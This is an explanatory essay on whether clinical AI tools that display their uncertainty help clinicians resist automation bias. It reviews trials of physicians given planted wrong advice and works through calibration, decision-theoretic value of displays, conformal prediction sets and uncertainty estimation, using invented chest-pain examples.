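# Whether clinical AI that shows its uncertainty keeps clinicians sceptical

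## Automation bias, calibration and how scepticism is measured

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, sort patients by urgency and suggest diagnoses. A clinician usually still makes the final decision, but this is a safeguard only if the clinician checks the tool's output. Some researchers argue that a tool should therefore show when its output is less certain, an approach called "humble" AI. It would do this through an uncertainty display, which is anything on the screen that tells the user how certain the model's output is for the current case, such as a percentage, a coloured light, a list of possible diagnoses or a phrase.

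Suppose a 60-year-old man arrives in an emergency department with sudden chest pain that runs through to his back. The tool suggests a heart attack and shows 94% confidence, but he has a tear in the wall of his aorta, and the blood thinners given for a heart attack could kill him. His doctor has eight other patients, finds the suggestion plausible and orders the blood thinners. If the tool had shown 55% and an amber light with the same suggestion, she might have sent him for a scan first. But she might also pause the next day over a patient with the same 55% who really is having a heart attack, and who loses heart muscle during the delay. The display is worth having only if catching errors prevents more harm than delaying correct treatment causes.

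### How large automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. The term began in aviation research and later spread to medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) notes that the bias can lead to commission errors, where the user follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where the user fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Most of the experiments concern commission errors. A warning shown beside a recommendation can do little to prevent omission errors, because in those cases the machine makes no recommendation.

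Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues measured the effect in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could freely consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model (a program that generates text). Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

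*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's registration, describes the scoring. Physicians named three candidate diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the answers as a percentage. The group given advice without planted errors averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group given advice with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

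The harm to a doctor who reads a wrong recommendation is probably larger than that. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, and the registered plan compares the groups across all six cases, three of which had no planted error.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result shows the ordinary effect of bad information. A wrong laboratory value or a mistaken referral letter would also make diagnoses worse, without showing a bias towards its source. The study's design does not rule this out. Neither group worked without AI, so the 14-point difference is between good and bad advice, and part of it may come from the good advice helping. The study also had no group that received the same errors from a human colleague.

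An older experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), did compare advice labelled as coming from an AI with advice labelled as coming from a human. Radiologists diagnosed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine about 38% better, but the label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. A news report, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was an AI or a human. In a follow-up to the 2021 experiment with the same materials, however, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians were more accurate when the label named an AI. All the advice in that study was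 correct, so the result has little bearing on how doctors treat a machine's errors.

It seems right to object that Qazi's trial does not show that doctors defer to machines in particular. But trained doctors in the trial accepted wrong advice they were free to ignore, and an uncertainty display is meant to help with that problem.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians direct evidence against an AI's classifications, which makes the results harder to explain by bad information alone. They recruited physicians through the survey platform Prolific and analysed data from 223, with 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as "highly sensitive" to a new drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The classifications were false because the drug worked equally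 well, or equally badly, in both groups. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "lowly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
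| Correct rating of effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

The physicians treated patients according to the false label, and in the second experiment they also came to believe that an ineffective drug worked. Their own treatment choices partly explain this. At the first experiment's treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because the physicians treated the two groups at different rates. The label would therefore seem correct to anyone who watched recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which gave little evidence that they recovered as often as treated patients.

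The physicians had no patient history, nothing to examine and no information on whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the result to real decisions. They had earlier found the same pattern among lay people, with labels that did not explicitly come from an AI, which again suggests that labels in general are sticky.

Estimates of the size of automation bias vary with study design. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck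 on Suggestions*, reports a much lower automation bias rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, once alone and once with AI. This measure is stricter because it counts only correct independent judgements that wrong advice then overturned, which leaves out cases the experts would have got wrong anyway. Time pressure seemed to make such reversals more severe but did not make them more frequent.

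### Calibration and resolution

The 94% and the 55% in the emergency department can guide the doctor only if they are related to actual outcomes. Calibration means that stated confidence matches actual frequency, so about 80% of the cases given 80% turn out as predicted. Resolution is how far a model's stated probabilities separate cases with different outcomes. A model can have either property without the other. Three invented models illustrate this, each assessing the same 100 patients, 20 of whom have the disease.

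| Model | Stated probability of disease | Patients who have it | Calibrated? | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% for everyone | 20 of 100 | Yes | 0 | 0.160 |
| Separating | 5% for 80 patients, 80% for 20 | 4 of the 80, 16 of the 20 | Yes | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| Overconfident | 1% for the same 80, 99% for the same 20 | 4 of the 80, 16 of the 20 | No | 0.090 | 0.079 |

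The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, so lower is better. For a base rate *b* it splits up as follows:

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + calibration error − resolution

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the true frequency in each group of patients. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's true frequency and the base rate. The separating model's resolution is 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.20)² + 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.20)² = 0.09.

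The base-rate model is perfectly calibrated but useless at the bedside, because it gives the doctor no reason to look harder at one patient than at another. The overconfident model scores far better, and anyone who knew its record could correct it by reading 99% as 80%. No such correction would help the base-rate model, which doesn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Overconfidence is still dangerous in practice, because four of the 20 patients marked 99% are healthy, and a busy doctor is least likely to check those cases.

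An uncertainty display should predict whether the AI's suggestion is right. A tool that is right 85% of the time and prints 85% beside every suggestion is calibrated but has no resolution, because the number doesn't help distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones. Something close to this happens in practice. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade magazine, that language models reported the same numeric confidence for patients from settings outside their training as for a textbook case.

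A second trial from Qazi's group used both sorts of information at once. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was the same for every case, and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers derived by averaging three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is encouraging, and the trial is the closest to the chest-pain example with real physicians. But physicians saw the two cues together, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the case-specific rating. The difference in average scores also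 cannot show whether that rating put physicians off good advice.

### Reliance, and what counts as scepticism

Answering that last question takes four outcomes:

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Studies often fill in only part of this table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, nearly all with lay people, and found that 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Leaving out under-reliance can make a display look better than it is. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without a display, doctors reject 5 of the 20 wrong answers and 4 of the 80 right ones. With the display, they reject 12 wrong answers and 14 right ones. Over-reliance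 falls from 75% to 40%, but team performance, the accuracy of the final decision, gets worse because doctors catch seven more errors and reject ten more correct answers.

The "appropriate" cells are also hard to interpret, because a doctor who had already reached the right diagnosis and then agrees with a correct AI hasn't shown any judgement about the AI. Most of the experiments in the review therefore ask people to decide alone first, then show them the advice and count how often they change their minds. But *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view. Experiments that make people commit first may therefore understate automation bias in clinics where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

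A display should preserve active scepticism, meaning that clinicians keep checking the AI's advice. This shows in how long they spend on the original evidence and whether they override wrong advice. Much of the literature measures self-reported trust instead. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used self-report, such as survey scales, 17 observed behaviour, and six compared trust with whether the AI was correct (some studies used several methods). Reported trust, confidence or willingness to use the tool rose in 28 studies, but Strong and colleagues warn against treating such increases as evidence that clinicians rely on the AI appropriately.

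A rise in trust could mean that doctors have become less sceptical, since people tend to check less when they trust more. It could also mean that doctors value a tool that shows its uncertainty and now check the uncertain cases more closely. The survey score would be the same in both cases. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and the ratings did not predict how much its labels influenced their treatment decisions.

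Reading time and gaze are more direct measures of checking. A researcher can log how long a radiologist keeps the original scan open, or use an eye tracker to see whether she looks at the scan or at the AI's answer. But a long look may reflect confusion, and a doctor who already has the AI's answer in mind may look only for what fits it. Strong and colleagues describe verification as hidden work that is essential for safety but reduces the time saved. A tool that keeps doctors sceptical may therefore score poorly in efficiency studies, which count checking time against it.

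How often clinicians override wrong advice is the most direct evidence of scepticism, provided the study also counts how often they reject right advice. Measuring this requires a known correct answer and enough errors to count, so experimenters plant many of them. The advice was wrong in half the cases for some physicians in Qazi's first trial, and in 12 of 40 cases in the main part of the mammogram study. Doctors who see errors this often have good reason to grow wary, and may behave quite differently from doctors who see one a month and have no such reason.

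In the position paper *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) doubt that trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task capture what clinicians need from a tool. Clinicians often follow only part of a recommendation. In an experiment the AI gives a second opinion on a well-defined case, but on a ward its output may appear after the doctor has placed the order. Even a wrong diagnosis can prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient, and clinicians may use an AI's explanation mainly to discuss a decision with a patient or colleague. They would keep reliance measures but use them in realistic work, for instance by letting radiologists write their diagnosis as free text.

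This criticism applies strongly to the experiments of Vinas and colleagues, whose physicians could only treat or not treat. It applies less to Qazi's first trial, where the scoring gave credit for evidence on both sides and for sensible next steps, and physicians with corrupted advice still did clearly worse. For uncertainty displays, the point about partial reliance matters most. A doctor who half believes the tool's diagnosis of a heart attack but still orders the scan has neither followed nor rejected the tool, and has responded as the amber uncertainty signal intended.

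## The argument for showing uncertainty and what decision theory adds

An amber light beside a wrong diagnosis helps the patient only if several things happen in turn. Written out as premises, the argument for showing uncertainty is:

1. The model's confidence is lower when its answer is more likely to be wrong.
2. The display conveys this to the clinician.
3. The clinician notices it.
4. The clinician then checks the evidence more closely.
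5. The checking corrects errors.

Each premise can fail while the other four hold. A tool may show 94% for a heart attack when the patient has a torn aorta, because tears were rare in its training data. The model's probabilities may be good, but the screen may show only the diagnosis. A doctor with eight other patients may not look at the light, or may see amber so often that she stops looking. She may notice it and order the blood thinners anyway because the diagnosis seems obvious. She may spend five more minutes on the heart tracing, which cannot rule out a tear.

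These failures compound. If each of the five steps worked for 80% of the wrong suggestions that reached it, the clinician would correct about 33 of every 100 wrong suggestions. Making the model's confidence a perfect guide to its errors would raise that only to about 41, because the other four steps would still fail in some cases.

All five premises concern wrong advice. The display must also leave most right advice alone.

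### What researchers have proposed and tested

Calls for medical AI to show uncertainty predate this year's papers. Fan (2025), in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, argued that a tool should explain where its uncertainty comes from as well as how large it is. That would help a doctor choose what to check, since repeating a scan may help if the image is blurred but not if the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework* project page lists two other pieces from 2025, a *Lancet* article on humility and curiosity in healthcare AI and the physician Leo Anthony Celi's *Teaching Machines to Doubt* in *Nature Medicine*.

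Celi leads the group behind BODHI, the most developed proposal. Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues first set it out in full in *Beyond overconfidence* (January 2026). They describe a largely fictional system called HECTOR, which reads a 78-year-old's chest X-ray and gives a 72% probability of fluid in the lungs, plus or minus 11 points. When the junior doctor disagrees and asks what the uncertainty is about, the screen highlights a patch of lung and displays a warning that the training data came mostly from younger patients. The paper is conceptual and presents no new data. It distinguishes useful restraint from hesitation that makes a tool useless. It also accepts that a well-designed system could fail if medical schools do not train doctors to question it, which in effect concedes that the steps involving the clinician are not automatic.

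The engineering version followed in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* in March. It includes the Epistemic Virtue Score, which Janan Arslan and Kurt Benke of the University of Melbourne developed. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes the score as a check on whether the model's confidence suits the uncertainty and complexity of the case. If confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system can flag the mismatch, request a test or more history, or recommend a specialist. In the chest-pain case, the useful output would be a request for a scan of the aorta.

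The team tested a way of prompting language models. According to *BODHI*, the software's PyPI page, the model first writes an analysis under set headings for its assessment, what is uncertain, what information is missing, any danger signs and what advice is safe. A second prompt then turns this into a reply that includes the questions and doubts. A grid called the Virtue Activation Matrix determines how the model responds, from "proceed and monitor" for simple cases with high confidence to handing over to a human expert for complex cases with low confidence.

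Arslan, Benke and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, tested this with two small models on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, OpenAI's set of difficult health conversations, and repeated everything five times. The before-and-after scores come from a news article, *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI*, in The Brighter Side of News.

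| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality without BODHI | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Overall quality with BODHI | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| Replies with a clarifying question, without BODHI | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Replies with a clarifying question, with BODHI | 97.3% | 73.5% |

Communication scores fell by about 12 points for both models. The team attributes this to the hedging in the replies, and suggests that the benchmark may give lower scores to behaviour that makes clinical AI safer. That may be so, but busy doctors also have to read the longer, more hesitant replies.

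The paper reports enormous effect sizes. GPT-4.1-mini's quality score, for example, rose by 16.6 points, or 11.56 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. That is far too small to be the spread between cases, so it is probably the spread between repeated runs. If so, the effect size shows that the gain is repeatable, but little about how much it would matter to a patient. The choice of model also matters more than the prompt. On the full HealthBench Hard set, OpenAI reported scores of 0.0% for GPT-4o and 46.2% for GPT-5-thinking, which is no longer a recent model.

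I would put most weight on the 97.3%, and not as a success.

If nearly every reply includes a question, the questions cannot help a doctor pick out the doubtful replies, just as an 85% printed beside every suggestion cannot. These were hard cases, so asking almost every time may have been right. But a clinician needs the models to ask less often when the information is complete, and the headline results do not show that they do. The benchmark shows that prompting makes models express doubt, but not that they express more of it when they are wrong. No clinicians took part, so it provides no evidence about the steps that involve them. Lange, a co-author, told Managed Healthcare Executive that BODHI is still a research framework, and MIT News reports plans to introduce it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health.

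The other prominent proposal is *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, which Andrea Sikora, Celi and Raja-Elie Abdulnour published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2026. Celi co-wrote both proposals, so they are not independent endorsements. According to CancerConnect's summary, *When AI Can’t Say “I Don’t Know”*, the three want clinical tools to flag missing or conflicting information, indicate when a question is out of scope, offer several explanations when no single one is clear, and request human review when confidence is low. Hospitals could also compare how often a tool expresses uncertainty with its accuracy and with patient outcomes.

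The article is a perspective piece and does not test this argument. It cites evidence that current models often miss reasons for doubt. Monnerat, in *Can AI Say "I Don't Know" in Clinical Medicine?*, cites a study of 300 written cases in which language models accepted a false detail 50% to 82% of the time. *The Hippocratic Oath AI Needs*, an essay from the company Rain Stella Technologies, describes another study, in which most models gave a dose for a Pokémon character that someone had added to a medication list. If a model accepts an invented drug, its confidence is not low, so a display of its uncertainty would not alert the clinician.

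Sikora, Celi and Abdulnour would treat expressing uncertainty as a competency with milestones, much as hospitals assess trainee doctors before letting them work with less supervision. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to tell a real gap in knowledge from hedging that a model has picked up in training, a problem BODHI also faces. Zhou and colleagues instead trained for the skill directly with ConfiDx, a language model that learned to recognise cases with too little data for a diagnosis. Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The value of doubt* that this ability makes such models more useful to physicians.

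An editorial excerpted in Bioethics Today's *Computer Says* suggests a variant that doesn't rely on the model's confidence, in which software could challenge physicians to justify their judgements or show them recent research that conflicts with their view. Such prompts could work even when the model is confidently wrong. But they would appear whether the advice was right or wrong, so they would take time with every patient.

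### What an ideal doctor would do with a probability

Decision theory can be used to calculate how much a perfectly rational doctor could gain from a display, leaving aside whether real doctors notice it. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, use the standard set-up, in which the patient's true state is unknown but the harm from each action in each state is known. The doctor chooses the action with the lowest expected harm given what she sees.

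Suppose the patient with chest pain has either a heart attack or a torn aorta, and a scan would show which. The units of harm here are invented.

| Action | Harm if heart attack | Harm if torn aorta | Best when the probability of a heart attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give blood thinners now | 0 | 100 | above 90% |
| Scan first | 10 | 10 | 20% to 90% |
| Withhold blood thinners, no scan | 50 | 0 | below 20% |

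If *p* is the probability of a heart attack, the expected harm is 100(1 − *p*) for blood thinners, 10 for the scan and 50*p* for withholding treatment. Blood thinners have a lower expected harm than the scan when *p* is above 0.9, and withholding treatment does when *p* is below 0.2. At 94%, the three expected harms are 6, 10 and 47, so she should treat. At 55%, they are 45, 10 and 27.5, so she should scan.

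If the tool is calibrated, the clinician can interpret its probabilities without knowing how it works or how often it has been wrong, because 94 of every 100 patients given a 94% probability of a heart attack do have one. This is why Hullman and colleagues call the probability of each state, given the available evidence, the most informative signal a display can provide to someone with no other information.

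Six of those 100 patients have a torn aorta, and the ideal doctor gives them all blood thinners. Calibration only limits this error to the rate that the harms justify. Hullman and colleagues similarly argue against judging decisions by their outcomes. A doctor who scans a patient at 55% and finds a heart attack made the right choice, even though the scan delayed treatment. Studies that count only correct final answers also treat a missed tear and an unnecessary scan as equally bad.

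Miscalibration does harm only when it moves a patient across a threshold. If the tool shows 55% and the true figure is 75%, the doctor scans either way. If it shows 94% and the true figure is 80%, she gives blood thinners, which has an expected harm of 20, compared with 10 for a scan. HECTOR's plus or minus 11 points would not change the decision of a doctor with these thresholds, because she would scan at both 61% and 83%.

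The thresholds also depend on where the doctor works. In a hospital where the nearest scanner is an hour away, a scan might count as a loss of 30 units, so scanning would be the best choice only between 60% and 70%. At 55%, the doctor there should withhold blood thinners without scanning. A percentage lets doctors in each hospital apply their own thresholds, whereas an amber light has thresholds already built in. For the same reason, rules for when to escalate need to combine the model's confidence with the stakes. BODHI's January paper sorts cases by complexity and stakes, and the March version sorts them by confidence and complexity, although MIT Critical Data also describes the grid in terms of uncertainty and stakes.

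### When one display is more informative than another

Hullman and colleagues measure the value of a display as the fall in expected harm when an ideal doctor can see it. For example, a calibrated tool might estimate the chance of a heart attack at 94% for 50 of 100 patients with chest pain, 55% for another 30 and 10% for the remaining 20. Without the tool, the doctor knows only that about 66% are having heart attacks, so she scans everyone, at 10 units of harm per patient. With it, she treats the first 50, scans the next 30 and withholds blood thinners from the last 20. The average harm falls to 7 units, so the display is worth 3 units per patient.

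Suppose the designers simplify the screen to two labels. They could keep the 94% group separate and call everyone else "uncertain", or keep the 10% group separate and call everyone else "heart attack likely". The last column of the table covers the case where blood thinners are ten times as harmful to a patient with a tear.

| Display | Average harm, original figures | Average harm, blood thinners ten times as harmful |
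|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 94% group or "uncertain" | 8 | 10 |
| 10% group or "heart attack likely" | 9 | 9 |
| All three percentages | 7 | 9 |

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell gave a precise meaning to "more informative". One source of information is more informative than another if every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with it, whatever their prior beliefs and the harms they face. He proved that this holds exactly when somebody could produce the second source from the first by discarding detail or adding random noise. The three percentages are therefore more informative than either pair of labels. But neither pair is more informative than the other, because the pair that leads to better decisions under some harms leads to worse ones under others. It may be impossible to say which simplified display is best until someone specifies the decision.

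Blackwell's ordering doesn't depend on how a model's outputs are labelled. The overconfident model in the previous section is therefore exactly as informative as the calibrated model that separated the same patients, at least to a doctor who knows the overconfident model's record. Doctors seldom know a model's record, but they don't need to if the model is calibrated, because they can take its stated probabilities at face value.

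In decision theory, more information can never hurt an ideal doctor, because she can ignore it without effort. A real doctor has to read it, may misunderstand it, and may come to doubt advice she should have taken. Decision theory therefore sets an upper limit on what a display can achieve, and experiments are needed to measure how close doctors get to it.

### When the doctor has information the model lacks

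In the situation described so far, the doctor has no information beyond the display. Hullman and colleagues point out that automation should then give the best results, with a human kept on for reasons such as liability. So the simple argument for calibrated probabilities is strongest where the doctor has least to contribute. On a real ward, she usually has more information because she has spoken to the patient and examined him.

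Suppose the clinician has felt the patient's pulses and found one weaker than the other. This is a sign of a torn aorta, but the tool's data don't include it. The next table gives invented figures for 2,000 patients, split by her view before she saw the tool's number.

| Patients with a heart attack | Tool shows 55% | Tool shows 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts a heart attack | 250 of 500 (50%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
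| Doctor thinks one likely | 300 of 500 (60%) | 934 of 940 (99%) |
| All patients | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 940 of 1,000 (94%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, yet following it is a mistake for the 60 patients at the top right. If the clinician gives blood thinners to all 1,000 patients shown 94%, the total harm is 6,000 units, because 60 of them have tears. If she withholds blood thinners from the 60 she doubted, the total harm is 900 units.

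The top row also shows that, among patients she doubts, heart attacks become rarer as the tool's number rises, so she should scan at 55% and withhold blood thinners at 94%. This might happen if tears that block a coronary artery produce the same heart tracing as a typical heart attack. No doctor would guess this from a display on which higher numbers seem more trustworthy.

Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez showed in 2023 that perfect calibration does not rule out such cases. They proposed a further condition, human alignment, which roughly requires that the true rate of disease never fall when the doctor's confidence, the model's confidence or both go up. If that holds, at least one optimal way for the doctor to use the display is to trust higher numbers more, as people already tend to do. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues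 present the result as an explanation for user studies in which better-calibrated scores did not help people more.

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means that the model's probabilities must be accurate at each level of the doctor's own confidence. In the example, 94% would have to be correct both for patients she is unsure about and for patients she isn't. The tool could do this only by taking her estimate as an input. A hospital would need to record the doctor's probability before showing her the model's, then collect enough outcomes at every confidence level to correct the model's numbers. This would be hard in an emergency department, though having doctors give their estimates first may also reduce automation bias.

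The problem remains when software combines the two judgments. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that when a program combines the model's probabilities with only the doctor's diagnosis, the result generally loses the doctor's calibration, because the diagnosis alone leaves out how sure she was. They also cite a result by Peng and colleagues that, when two or more predictors give calibrated probabilities, no fixed rule for combining them, apart from trivial ones, can guarantee results at least as good as the worst predictor's.

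The example is extreme, and nobody knows how often a higher number should lower a doctor's trust. She seems much more likely to make the milder mistake of abandoning good evidence of her own because a calibrated number contradicts it.

### Why the best use of a prediction set is unclear

Some displays replace the percentage with a conformal prediction set, a list of possible answers built to include the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. The list is longer when the model is less sure. For the man with chest pain, the list might be "heart attack, torn aorta".

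Hullman and colleagues argue that the best use of such a list is not fully defined, because the list doesn't show which entries are more likely. They describe several strategies a doctor might follow. Between them, these strategies lead to all three actions when applied to the harms above, ignoring the 5% of lists that miss the true answer.

| How the doctor uses the list | Probability of a heart attack | Action |
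|---|---|---|
| Keeps her earlier belief that a heart attack is 19 times as likely as a tear | 95% | Blood thinners |
| Treats both entries as equally likely | 50% | Scan |
| Guards against the worst case on the list | Not used | Scan |
| Knows that 15% of past patients with this list had heart attacks | 15% | Withhold |

She would do best if she knew the record of each list, but few doctors could, since a tool with many diagnoses can produce thousands of different lists. Guarding against the worst case is better justified. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that a cautious decision-maker who knows only the coverage rate should choose the action whose worst outcome on the list is least bad. In this example that action is the scan, whose worst harm is 10, compared with 100 and 50 for the other two options.

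Such caution may suit medicine, but it can increase expected harm because it gives a remote possibility the same weight as a strong one. If 97% of patients with this list had heart attacks, giving blood thinners immediately would have an expected harm of 3, but the cautious doctor would still scan, with a harm of 10.

The 95% is also easy to misread, because it is an average over patients and does not apply to the particular list on the screen. If nine patients in ten belong to common groups with 99% coverage, coverage for the remaining tenth can be as low as 59% and the average will still be 95%. Hullman and colleagues note that even some applied papers mistakenly describe these sets as personalised measures of uncertainty.

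In Blackwell's terms, a list made from the model's probabilities can't be more informative than the probabilities, because software produces it by discarding detail. The case for lists therefore has to rest on doctors' limits. A doctor who can't consider every diagnosis may do better with a short list that directs her attention. Hullman and colleagues describe interviews by Lu and colleagues in which clinicians said they would use prediction sets to decide which patients to keep in hospital and to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. For the second use, the screen only has to show "torn aorta", with or without a percentage, and the doctor treating the man with chest pain has to read it before ordering the blood thinners.

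## How models estimate their own uncertainty and how well it tracks their errors

The doctor treating the man with chest pain can see "torn aorta" on the model's list only if the model gives a tear a high enough probability. Percentages and amber lights also rely on the model's estimates, so whether they can warn her depends on how its developers calculate those estimates.

### From raw scores to probabilities

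A typical medical classifier ends by computing a raw score *z* for each diagnosis it can give. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the scores are 5 for a heart attack, 2 for a torn aorta and 1 for pneumonia. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

Training often makes a model's probability for its top diagnosis too high. The usual penalty for each training case is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. Raising *p* from 94% to 99% cuts the penalty from 0.06 to 0.01, so training keeps raising *p* even after the model gets the case right. A large network can fit its training cases almost perfectly. It then gives similarly extreme probabilities for new patients, although it is wrong about more of them.

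Softmax also has to divide 100% among the diagnoses the model can give, even if the patient has something else. Its output depends on the gaps between scores, whatever caused them. A heart tracing unlike any in the training data could double all three scores, which would raise the model's probability of a heart attack to 99.7%.

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. The developer divides every score by a number *T* before applying softmax:

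*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest average penalty on patients the model did not train on. For an overconfident model, *T* is above 1. With *T* = 2, the three probabilities become 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. A heart attack is still the top diagnosis, so accuracy doesn't change, but a doctor who gives blood thinners only when its probability is above 90% would now order a scan first.

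However, the same *T* applies to every patient. It corrects average overconfidence among patients like those the developer used to choose it, but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. When there are only two possible diagnoses, it cannot change how patients rank by confidence.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

A prediction of 55% can mean that the case is ambiguous, because a tear and a heart attack sometimes produce the same tracing. A scan would help then, but more training data would not. It can also mean that the model has seen few patients like this one, and a model with different training data might give a very different number. Researchers call doubt about an ambiguous case aleatoric uncertainty and doubt due to unfamiliar data epistemic uncertainty, but a single softmax output does not separate the two.

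Developers can estimate a model's uncertainty by comparing repeated predictions for the same patient. In an ensemble, they train several copies of the model from different random starting points and compare the answers. Dropout sampling takes less computing because it needs only one model. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, to keep the network from depending too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but if they leave it on, each run uses a slightly different network. The spread of answers then indicates how much the prediction depends on the details of the network. Researchers have shown this spread to pharmacists as a histogram.

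For *K* runs that give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ with average *p̄*, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) + variance of *p*ₖ between runs

The first part reflects ambiguity and the second disagreement between runs. Here are two invented patients with the same average:

| | Probability of a heart attack in five runs | Average | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
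|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous case | 53%, 54%, 55%, 56%, 57% | 55% | 0.2473 | 0.0002 |
| Unfamiliar case | 95%, 80%, 70%, 20%, 10% | 55% | 0.1335 | 0.1140 |

A screen that shows only the 55% hides this difference. But disagreement reveals a gap in the training data only if the runs give different answers for the missing cases. If none of the five copies trained on a torn aorta, all five may give a patient who has one a 94% chance of a heart attack. Dropout runs are especially likely to share a mistake, since they all use parts of the same network.

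### Measuring whether confidence tracks errors

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin *m* by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The earlier formula for the Brier score also applies here, with *b* as the model's overall accuracy. Statisticians call the formula's calibration error term "reliability", although lower values are better, and call *b*(1 − *b*) "base-rate uncertainty".

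Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 51 are right, and 70% confidence in 40 answers, of which 24 are right. Another model also gets 75 of 100 answers right but states 75% confidence in every one.

| | Varied confidence | Always 75% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.07 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.0055 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.015 | 0 |
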